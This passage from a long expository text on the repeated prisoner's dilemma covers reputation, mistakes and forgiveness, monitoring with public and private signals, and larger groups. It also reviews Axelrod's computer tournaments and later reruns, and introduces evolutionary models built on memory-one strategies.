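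For a ten-round game, this formula guarantees that A will imitate tit-for-tat in the first round only if q is above 0.75. However, Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose. Even if B were certain that A played tit-for-tat, the formula would allow nine rounds with defection, whereas B would defect only in the last.

If B knows that A is selfish but A isn't sure that B knows, A still has a reason to pretend otherwise, and B has a reason to act deceived. The type of doubt matters more than whether B is in doubt. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation can then last until near the end only if both players have this doubt about each other, and even then it is one equilibrium among several. Andreoni and Miller tested the original model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found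 that it predicted their behaviour fairly well.

Doubt about whether players are rational also brings back the folk theorem's problem of too many equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin had shown that a suitable kind of irrational player can support almost any outcome, and had hoped that theorists could judge an equilibrium by how plausible the required irrationality was. Benoît and Krishna showed that all these outcomes can be supported by a single type of player, who is indifferent between all outcomes and appears, with small probability, only near the end of the game. They suggest that "senility" describes this better than irrationality.

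### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Mistakes can ruin cooperation even when the game has no known end. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat and A defects by accident in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

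The players take turns retaliating until someone slips again, and each averages 2.5 per round in the meantime. If the player who was about to retaliate accidentally cooperates, mutual cooperation resumes. If the other player accidentally defects, both defect until a third slip restarts the alternating retaliation.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move with the same small probability in every round. In the long run, they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in feuds, in which they take turns exploiting each other. Each of the four payoffs is therefore equally common, and the average is (T + R + P + S)/4, or 2.25 instead of 3. The error rate doesn't appear in the formula because rarer mistakes start fewer feuds but also end fewer of them. Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain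 Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

The error rate determines how quickly mistakes lower tit-for-tat's expected payoff. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the payoff is about 2.90 in the tenth round, 2.58 in the fiftieth and 2.38 in the hundredth. Tit-for-tat's weakness may hardly matter in a short relationship between players who rarely make mistakes.

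### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. A player using generous tit-for-tat cooperates after their partner cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability g after their partner defects. A higher g ends feuds sooner, but if g is too high, a selfish partner can profit by defecting.

For a very patient partner, there are two limits on g. A partner who always defects gets T with probability g and P otherwise. This is no better than R if g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the usual payoffs. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R, or 2 points, and in the next round loses R − S, or 3 points, with probability 1 − g. This is unprofitable if g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3. The most generous safe level is the smaller of the two:

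g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

The biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found the same level in 1992 when they simulated evolving populations. A less patient partner cares less about retaliation, so the limit is lower. It is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3.

With g = 1/3, a slip leads to two retaliations on average. Each round in which one player exploits the other lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1 point, so the slip and the retaliations lower it by 3 points in total. If 1% of moves go wrong, each player averages about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit-for-tat.

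Molander says that generosity need not expose a player to exploitation, which is true in the sense that no partner can earn more by defecting than by cooperating. But a partner who defects anyway averages 2.33 per round against a generous player, who gets only 0.67. An ordinary tit-for-tat player would get 1 per round after the first. Generosity is therefore a good choice when partners respond to incentives.

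Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from mistaken defections without randomising. Each player starts in good standing, loses it by defecting without justification, and regains it by cooperating. A defection is justified only if the partner is in bad standing and the defector is not. A contrite player defects when justified and cooperates otherwise. If A defects by mistake in round 3, B defects in round 4, but A cooperates because it is in bad standing. This restores A's good standing, and both cooperate again in round 5.

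This also makes retaliation credible. B gets 5 instead of 3 by retaliating and doesn't start a feud, so B has no reason to forgive the slip. A would gain 1 point by refusing the punishment but would only postpone it. When δ is at least 2/3, contrite tit-for-tat is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which ordinary tit-for-tat generally isn't.

However, contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. Suppose A cooperates but B mistakenly sees a defection. B retaliates, thinking this is justified, and A retaliates in turn because B's defection looks unprovoked. Each keeps regarding the other as the offender, so the alternating feud returns. Generous tit-for-tat still ends such a feud, because its forgiveness doesn't depend on who started it. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, also lets a pair recover from an occasional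 slip.

### Punishing players who have done nothing wrong

In many situations, players see only signals of each other's moves. In the standard example, given by Edward Green and Robert Porter in 1984, members of a cartel can't observe each other's output, only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak. They deter cheating by starting a price war of limited length whenever the price falls too far.

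Suppose both players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma see the same signal after each round. The signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperated and 0.5 if one defected. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are now averages, so a player can't work out the partner's move from a single score. The players cooperate until a bad signal appears, then both defect for a while before cooperating again.

If both players follow this strategy, every bad signal during cooperation is bad luck, and both know it. They must still carry out the punishment, because defecting would have no consequences if they ignored bad signals. Punishing is also in each player's interest, since the other is about to defect.

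At δ = 0.9, five rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating, and each player averages about 2.46 points per round, compared with 2.05 if the punishment were permanent. No punishment length can raise the average above 2.5, however patient the players are. A defection gains 2 points and raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.4, so the punishment must reduce the defector's future payoff by at least 2/0.4 = 5 points. Players who cooperate still face a 10% risk of this punishment in every round of cooperation, which lowers their average payoff by at least 0.5 points per round.

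The loss is so large because every punishment hurts both players. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for public signals, which shows that patient players can do better if the signals carry enough information about who defected. The players can then move some future payoff from the suspect to the other player, with almost no loss in total. Innocent suspects still lose payoff, but they gain when suspicion falls on the other player.

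The proof builds on a method by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) explain in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* that the game beginning at any later date is identical to the original one. A theorist can therefore describe an equilibrium by the players' current moves and the payoffs promised after each signal, provided the promised payoffs also belong to equilibria. In consequentialist conditional cooperation, an agent judges its partner by the agent's own payoffs. These are also a noisy signal, but the partner may not see the same one.

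### When each player sees a different signal

Firms that give secret discounts may see only their own sales, so each has private evidence about the others. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) explain in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* why grim trigger then fails even if the signals are almost perfect. Suppose A sees a sign that B defected in the first round. If A believes that B is following the agreed strategy, the signal must be a mistake. B has probably seen A cooperate and expects to go on cooperating, so retaliating would probably start a real conflict. A therefore ignores the signal. But B can foresee this and defect in the first round without being punished.

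Hitoshi Matsushima formalised this reasoning as a theorem. If the players' signals are independent, and their strategies don't randomise and depend only on their beliefs about what the other has seen, the only equilibria repeat a one-shot equilibrium in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore always defect.

Later work dropped one or another of these conditions. If the players usually receive the same signal, a player who sees a bad one can expect that the partner saw it too. If each player sometimes defects from the start, a bad signal is evidence that the partner really is a defector. In a third method, each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so beliefs don't matter. Ely and colleagues call such equilibria belief-free.

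This can be done with two probabilities. Take δ = 0.9, and suppose for now that the signals are perfect. Player A starts by cooperating and switches to defecting with probability 1/9 after each defection by B. Once defecting, A switches back with probability 1/18 after each cooperation by B. While A is cooperating, cooperation gives B an expected total of 30. Defecting gives B 5 now, but the expected total is still 30 because A may switch to defecting. While A is defecting, either move gives B an expected total of 10. B is therefore willing to use the same rule, which makes A indifferent between cooperating and defecting too.

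When the signals are independent and wrong 5% of the time, the same construction works with probabilities of about 0.13 and 0.07, and the players average 2.89 per round. B doesn't need to guess what A has seen, because both moves are equally good for B whatever A has seen. Ely and Välimäki (1999) used strategies of this kind in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* to prove that patient players with sufficiently accurate private signals can reach any feasible and individually rational payoffs.

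But indifferent players have no reason to stick to the required probabilities. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, shows that essentially no belief-free equilibria are evolutionarily stable, because small changes in how potential opponents behave can upset them. The probabilities also depend on δ, so a player who is slightly more patient than expected is no longer indifferent. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) shows that, with independent private signals, defection in every round is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that doesn't depend on a precise discount factor. Ely and colleagues also found that in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free strategies can't support the full range of payoffs in the folk theorem, even when the noise almost disappears.

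If signals are less accurate, players can judge each other over many rounds. A single signal that is wrong 40% of the time is weak evidence, but over 1,000 rounds a steady cooperator would produce about 400 bad signals and a steady defector about 600. It is difficult to keep players cooperating throughout the review, because a player who can tell from their own signals how it is going may decide that they have already passed or failed, and stop cooperating. Early versions avoided this problem by assuming independent signals. Communication can also help. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves a folk theorem for players who can send each other messages that do not directly affect payoffs.

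Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, then showed that the folk theorem holds in two-player games even if the players can't exchange messages. The result covers almost all monitoring arrangements in which each player can receive enough different signals. Private monitoring therefore doesn't rule out cooperation between two sufficiently patient players, although the strategies in the proof are far more complicated than tit-for-tat.

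### Precision and patience

Folk theorems usually hold the quality of the signals fixed and let δ approach 1. They don't say how much patience is enough for signals of a given quality. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a limit that applies to every Nash equilibrium, with public or private signals:

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

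All three quantities are averages over the whole game. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. If a signal about each move is correct with probability π, the detectability of defecting instead of cooperating is (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)). This is 0 for a signal that is right 50% of the time and about 7.1 for one that is right 90% of the time. The formula includes payoff variance because a player can be rewarded or punished only if payoffs vary.

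For the usual payoffs, the inequality limits how often both players can cooperate. These are the highest possible shares of rounds, with later rounds weighted less:

| Signal correct | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 37% | 87% |
| 60% | 71% | 96% |
| 75% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Actual equilibria may fall well below these ceilings. Still, the table shows that patience can make up for poor signals, because it gives players more time to reward and punish each other. If detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, the players behave almost as if each round were the only one. If detectability is much larger than 1 − δ and the signals are public, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem under some further conditions.

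The limit holds even if a neutral mediator collects everyone's signals and advises the players, so sharing information can't overcome it. A related paper, *Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022), shows that private signals or strategies can sometimes raise payoffs at a given δ but can't make payoffs approach efficiency any faster as δ rises.

### Why larger groups are harder

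David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the others.

Withdrawing cooperation hurts only the defector in a pair, but in a group it usually hurts the other cooperators too. In a three-player public goods game like that of Tewolde and colleagues, each player has 1 point to keep or contribute, and each contribution is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. If only A keeps the point, A gets 2 and the others get 1 each. If B then retaliates by keeping its point too, while C still contributes, A and C each lose 0.5, which leaves A with 1.5 and C with 0.5.

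C may then retaliate too, and cooperation collapses. Ignoring a single free-rider would avoid this, but then everyone would want to be that free-rider. Accidents are also more frequent in larger groups. If each player slips in 1% of rounds, someone slips in about 2% of rounds in a pair, 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred. A large group that stopped cooperating after every slip would hardly ever cooperate.

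*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) relates the patience and information needed for cooperation to group size. Without mistakes, a signal that shows only whether anyone defected can support cooperation in a group of any size, because each player's defection is certain to trigger it. With independent mistakes, one player's choice rarely changes such a signal, and the information the group needs in each round grows in proportion to its size. Cooperation is impossible if information per person is too low compared with 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor.

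Checking individual players at random is close to the best possible arrangement if the group can punish those it catches without punishing everyone else. Collective punishment, such as ending cooperation whenever the number of good results falls below a threshold, is much less effective because one person's effort seldom decides whether a large group reaches the threshold. The threat motivates people only if the punishment is enormous compared with the gain from defecting, which requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow exponentially with the size of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that a Quebec maple-syrup cartel with more than 7,000 producers instead monitors individual sales and penalises those who break the rules.

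Targeting is impossible if people meet at random and can't recognise one another. Sugaya and Wolitzky study such a population in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), where some players may be committed to always taking the same action. They show that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is impossible under a condition on how the number of these players varies.

In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022), large populations can't sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some players may never contribute. This holds even if players can recognise each other and pay money to the individuals who contribute.

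## Computer tournaments from 1980 to 2025

Equilibrium theory gives a selfish player little advice on how to play against a stranger. No strategy is best against every partner. The best first move is to defect against always-cooperate but, for a patient player, to cooperate against grim trigger, and nobody can tell the two apart before that move. A strategy's success therefore depends on which partners it meets. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this by asking people to write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and having the programs play each other.

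### The first tournament

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported on a round robin between 14 programs, most of them written by experts in game theory, and one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. With the usual payoffs, steady mutual cooperation earned each program 600 points and steady mutual defection 200. Entrants knew the number of rounds and aimed to score as many points as possible across all matches.

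The simplest program, tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points per match. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score of every match. Its first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.

The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are not the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the other seven programs between 276 and 401. Two nice programs earned about 600 points each when they met, so the order among the eight depended on their matches with the other seven. Axelrod called two of the lower-ranked programs, by James Graaskamp and Leslie Downing, "kingmakers" because they had the most influence on that order.

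| Nice program | Average | vs Graaskamp | vs Downing | vs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 441 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 573 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | 464 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 | 507 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 | 543 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 | 592 |
| Friedman (grim trigger) | 473 | 307 | 207 | 598 |
| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 | 598 |

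Downing's program was a selfish learner that estimated how often its partner cooperated after the program cooperated (α) and after it defected (β). According to the documentation of Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies, the program then compared 3α, the expected payoff from always cooperating, with 5β + (1 − β), the expected payoff from always defecting. It initially assumed that its partner was unresponsive, so it opened by defecting.

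Against tit-for-tat, α is close to 1 and β close to 0, so the learner expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and cooperation looks better. Against grim trigger, entered by James Friedman, the learner's opening defection ends all cooperation, so both estimates fall towards 0 and the learner keeps defecting. Grim trigger's threat deters only players who know about it in advance. The learner had to discover it by experiment, and against it grim trigger earned about a third as much as tit-for-tat. Grim trigger did better against the random program, where there was nothing to gain by forgiving.

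Tit-for-tat won the tournament without outscoring its partner in any match. It defects only after its partner has, so it can't defect more often than its partner. It either ties or finishes 5 points behind if the partner defects in the last round. It won because other programs usually earned less from the same partners.

Tit-for-tat's worst result came against Johann Joss's program, which copied tit-for-tat but defected 10% of the time after its partner cooperated. These defections soon locked the two programs into mutual defection. Tit-for-tat averaged 225 points and Joss's program averaged 230.

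The known ending had only a small effect, although backward induction implies that every program should have defected from the start. Two of the eight nice programs, Tideman and Chieruzzi's and Stein and Rapoport's, defected in the last two rounds, so each scored 600 points in its match with tit-for-tat, which scored 595.

### The second tournament

Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes the second tournament, whose entrants received an analysis of the first. Axelrod got 62 entries from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and again added a random program. He also replaced the known ending with an announced 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move. This makes δ about 0.997, far more than two tit-for-tat players need to sustain cooperation. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair.

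Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. All of the top fifteen programs were nice except Paul Harrington's, which came eighth.

Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, also shows how much a strategy's success depends on the other entrants. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod reported that it would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. By then, some entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving partners. One of these, Tester, defected in the first round to see whether its partner would retaliate. If the partner did, Tester cooperated and then played tit-for-tat. If not, it soon began defecting in every other round, which tit-for-two-tats never punishes. This earned Tester an average of 4 points per round and tit-for-two-tats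 1.5. Tester came only 46th, but it lowered the rank of programs that were slow to retaliate.

### Four properties and an ecological rerun

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, so it doesn't start conflicts. It is provokable, so it retaliates at once and discourages further defection. It is forgiving, so cooperation can resume. It is clear, so a partner can work out that cooperation is worthwhile. He advised players not to be envious of a partner's score and not to be too clever.

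The first tournament offers some evidence for each property. The top eight programs were all nice and the rest were not, and the matches with Downing's program show the value of forgiveness. Retaliation limited the losses from partners that defected repeatedly. The evidence for clarity comes from an anonymous entry whose rule for adjusting its cooperation was so complicated that many other programs could not distinguish it from a random one. It averaged 282 points, barely more than the random program's 276. But tit-for-tat has all four properties, so its victories don't show how much each one contributed.

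A program can also do well by exploiting weak opponents that nobody would keep using. Axelrod tested for this by rerunning the second tournament as an ecological simulation, in which each program's share of the population depended on its average score against the current mixture of programs. A program that scored 10% above the population's average increased its share by 10% in the next generation. Unlike simulations with mutation, the rerun introduced no new strategies.

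The share of Harrington's program grew at first, while there were plenty of programs to exploit. These had become rare after about 200 generations, and its share then fell until it died out by the thousandth generation. Tit-for-tat was by then the most common program and was still growing faster than any other. In this setting, exploitative programs declined because they drove out the programs they exploited, while programs that did well with each other gained more such partners as they spread.

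### Why reruns of the first tournament disagree

The code of the first tournament is lost, so later researchers have had to rewrite the programs from Axelrod's descriptions. *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), on the blog Un peu de math, describes a rerun with 500 repetitions using Axelrod-Python. Tit-for-tat came eighth of 15. Bernard Grofman's program won. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise cooperates with probability 2/7.

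A later tutorial, Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament*, repeats the tournament five times, as Axelrod did. Tit-for-tat comes fourth in the main example, and first and third with two other random seeds. The maintainers add that tit-for-tat typically doesn't win.

The most likely explanation is that the reconstructed programs differ from the originals. Reconstructing the two kingmakers, Downing's and Graaskamp's programs, required guesswork. Axelrod's description doesn't make clear that Downing's program defected in the second round as well as the first, and the Axelrod-Python maintainers got this detail from a later presentation. Graaskamp's program tested whether it was facing tit-for-tat, a copy of itself or a program called Analogy, about which no information survives. According to the Axelrod-Python change log, the maintainers rewrote the first-tournament programs and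 corrected Downing's after the 2019 rerun, which may be why tit-for-tat's rank changed.

Chance also affects the results, because several programs use random numbers. Tit-for-tat originally beat the second-placed program by 4 points in about 500, and with margins this small, five repetitions can't reliably identify the best program.

The reruns therefore cast doubt on tit-for-tat's first place, but they don't prove that Axelrod's result was wrong. They support his broader finding about niceness. The same eight programs filled the top eight places in 2019, with similar scores. In the blog's simulation where each program's share grew according to its success, all eight survived and the rate of cooperation approached 100%.

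### Running the second tournament again

The programs from the second tournament do survive, in the old programming language Fortran. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, made them run on modern computers with minimal changes and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. These are the results for some of the leading programs:

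| Author of program | Original rank | New rank | Points per round | Share of runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |
| Borufsen | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 0% |
| Adams | 5 | 3 | 2.826 | 0.4% |
| Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |

Tit-for-tat's victory was therefore not a fluke, although it lost more than a third of the runs. Most ranks changed by three places or fewer. The main exception among the leaders was Danny Champion's program, whose surviving code contains an error that could carry its count of the partner's cooperative moves over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the error, but they don't know whether it affected the original result or whether Axelrod used a different version.

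Otto Borufsen's program, the closest rival, was a more elaborate version of tit-for-tat. It had ways to escape from runs of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 rounds, it checked whether its partner seemed to be playing randomly or mostly defecting, and if so, it switched to defecting.

Across the field, programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the entrants' knowledge of the first tournament's result, which led many to imitate tit-for-tat or write programs that would cooperate with it. Tit-for-tat does well in such a field because it earns nearly 3 points a round with most partners and rarely needs to do anything more sophisticated.

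To test how much the result depended on which programs had entered, Knight and colleagues added every possible set of one to four newcomers from a pool of 209 other strategies. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These figures are not comparable with the 63% above because they use scores averaged over many repetitions, which removes most of the luck. Tit-for-tat usually still won after a few programs were added, but the original programs made up more than nine-tenths of every field.

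When all 209 strategies competed together, tit-for-tat wasn't among the top 16. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Training algorithms produced eleven of the fifteen strategies above it. Two of the other four were versions of Gradual, which responds to a partner's first defection with one defection, to the second with two, and so on. After each round of retaliation, it cooperates twice to help restore mutual cooperation.

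### Clever, slightly envious and adapted to the field

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) developed the trained strategies in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using algorithms to tune them for high scores against more than 170 opponents from the same library. The resulting strategies tended to cooperate with strong partners and exploit weak ones, whereas tit-for-tat keeps cooperating with a partner that never retaliates. They also had an advantage in later tournaments because they met many of the opponents they had been trained against.

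Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew random groups of 3 to 195 strategies and ran about 45,600 tournaments. Some tournaments had a fixed length, some had a random ending, some had noise, and some had both noise and a random ending. Their main analysis leaves out tournaments in which the chance of an error or the chance of ending was above 10% per round.

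No strategy did well in every type of tournament. Trained strategies took most of the top places when matches had a fixed length and no noise. Two others in the top 15, BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, used the known length to defect in the last two rounds, much as two of the nice programs had done in 1980.

Glynatsi and colleagues recommend five properties for a strategy. They keep Axelrod's advice to be nice, at least when there is no noise or matches are long. They also keep reciprocity, but advise players to be quick to retaliate in short matches and generous when there is noise. Unlike Axelrod, they found that winners were often clever and a little envious, meaning that the winners sometimes behaved like strategies designed to earn more than their partners. The fifth property is adapting to the other entrants. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average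 entrant.

This last result may explain tit-for-tat's early success, because a strategy that copies each partner cooperates about as often as its partners do. But the fact that the winner's cooperation rate matches the average doesn't show that a strategy would win by aiming for the average. Whom a strategy cooperates with also matters, and one that cooperated at random at the average rate would give its partners no reason to cooperate.

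The evidence for generosity is also mixed. Winners of noisy tournaments often cooperated after a partner had exploited them, but across all entrants, strategies that did so more often tended to rank lower, even with noise. This may be because many strategies in the library forgive without checking whether forgiveness works.

### Noise

In theory, even rare mistakes eventually ruin cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. Axelrod's original tournaments had no mistakes, though some programs were designed to defect at random. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod added random errors to the second tournament's field and entered three strategies proposed as remedies. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against programs that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment after its own mistakes, did even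 better once the others had adapted. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. It returns to cooperation after mutual defection, so a partner that always defects can exploit it every other round.

Knight and colleagues also tested the original entries with 1% noise. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost first place. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. Knight and colleagues note that the test isn't entirely fair, because entrants would probably have prepared for the noise if they had known about it.

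Some of the old programs still did well with noise. In the field of 272 strategies, the best original entry came 16th without noise, fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Features that had been of little use in a cooperative field without errors became valuable with noise.

In the noisy tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues, a strategy called DBS came first at least half the time. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed it to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. It keeps a model of how its partner usually behaves and doesn't immediately retaliate against a move that doesn't fit the model. This takes more memory than tit-for-tat, which treats every defection alike.

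### Colluding programs in 2004

A 2004 contest marking twenty years since Axelrod's book included noise, drew 223 programs, and let each entrant submit several. A team from the University of Southampton submitted about 60, which used their opening moves as a code to recognise each other. Once they did, most cooperated unconditionally while a chosen few defected against them. The team took the first three places.

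A chosen program earned 5 points a round from each helper, compared with the 3 it would have earned from steady cooperation. The helpers scored 0 in these rounds, and many finished near the bottom. Programs were ranked by their individual scores, so the points the team lost overall did not count against its best program.

The helpers sacrificed their own payoffs with no prospect of return, so this was not self-interested reciprocity. The team was the selfish player, since it controlled many programs and cared only about the best of them. The contest shows that a strategy's success can depend on who owns the other entrants as well as on how they play. Tit-for-tat has no defence against this because it can't stop two other programs from transferring points between them.

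### Objections to tit-for-tat's reputation

Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat's victories depended on Axelrod's choice of format, criterion and payoffs. To test the format, they divided the first tournament's 15 programs into three groups of five, with each group's winner going on to a final. They tried all 756,756 divisions, using the original match scores. Tit-for-tat reached the final most often, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30% and Stein and Rapoport's won 25%.

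These are the two nice programs that defected in the last two rounds. The finalists were nearly always nice, so gaining a few points at the end could decide the final. When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice programs, tit-for-tat tied for last place, but first and last were only about 5 points apart in a total of nearly 4,800. The format therefore affects which program wins, but it hardly affects the case for being nice, because the same eight programs together won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments.

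Rapoport and colleagues also object to ranking programs by points. Most sports count wins, and by that standard tit-for-tat comes last. Joss's program outscored 12 of its 14 opponents but came 12th on points (the paper credits these wins to Feld's program, but the match scores show they were Joss's). In the 2004 contest, programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

For players who care only about their own payoff, this objection is weak. They do better by tying at 600 than by winning 230 to 225. No partner can outscore always-defect, so counting wins favours behaviour that lowers both players' scores. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* gives another example, from a 19-strategy tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012. Extort-2, a strategy designed to gain more from a relationship than its partner does, came second in wins but 18th in points.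 A generous strategy from the same family came first in points and 16th in wins.

The objection about payoffs is harder to dismiss. Rapoport and colleagues suggest a game with payoffs of 200, 1, −1 and −200, in which one defection could wipe out the gains from a long period of cooperation. δ would have to be at least 0.99 by the formula for a tit-for-tat pair, compared with 2/3 for Axelrod's payoffs. They also cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different strategies won under different payoffs.

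The game theorist Ken Binmore made the broader criticism that the folk theorem had already implied that many strategies besides tit-for-tat could support cooperation. Which of them prospers in a simulation depends on the starting population. Even in Axelrod's ecological rerun, tit-for-tat became the largest part of a mixture but did not take over.

Axelrod had tried to check whether tit-for-tat's victory depended on which programs it faced. He found that a program's scores against just five of the others explained about 98% of the variation in overall averages. He then constructed six hypothetical tournaments, five that each gave extra weight to one of these opponents and a sixth that magnified the variation the five left unexplained. Tit-for-tat won five of the six and came second in the other, which is good evidence that its victory didn't depend on the exact mixture of entries. But all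 six used the same programs, written by people who had read about tit-for-tat's first victory, so they didn't test it against the strategies that later researchers invented.

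## Simulated populations that copy, mutate or adjust their strategies

Many later simulations let new strategies keep appearing, unlike Axelrod's ecological rerun. In a typical model, each player earns a payoff π against the others and compares it with the payoff π′ of a randomly chosen role model. The player copies the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))), where β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 this probability is always 1/2, and at high β players nearly always copy those who earn more. Occasionally a player mutates instead, switching to a random strategy.

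In these simulations, strategies tend to spread if they give high payoffs to the players who use them, without any player planning ahead or caring about the others. The models can therefore suggest which of the folk theorem's many equilibria selfish players would reach.

### Strategies as four probabilities

The full set of strategies is far too large to search, so most researchers restrict players to memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. Outcomes are written with the player's own move first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected.

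| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When two memory-one players meet, each outcome determines the probabilities of the next one, so their game is a Markov chain. Suppose that after the current outcome one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The next outcome is CC with probability pq, CD with p(1 − q), DC with (1 − p)q and DD with (1 − p)(1 − q). If both players make occasional mistakes, the shares of rounds they spend in the four outcomes settle at fixed values, however the game began. With these shares written as v, a player's long-run average payoff is

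3v_CC + 0v_CD + 5v_DC + 1v_DD.

In the long run, two error-prone tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, so their average payoff is 2.25 per round. Most of the models use this long-run average, so they treat players as infinitely patient.

### Evolutionary stability

The biologist John Maynard Smith used evolutionary stability to test whether a strategy can last. Let π(p, q) be the payoff to strategy p against strategy q. Then p is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy q, either π(p, p) > π(q, p), or π(p, p) = π(q, p) and π(p, q) > π(q, q). Mutants are rare at first, so almost everyone's partner uses p, and a mutant dies out if it does worse against p than p does. If it does equally well against p, it still dies out if p does better in the rare meetings with mutants than mutants do against each other. A Nash equilibrium allows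 ties against p without this second requirement, so evolutionary stability is stricter.

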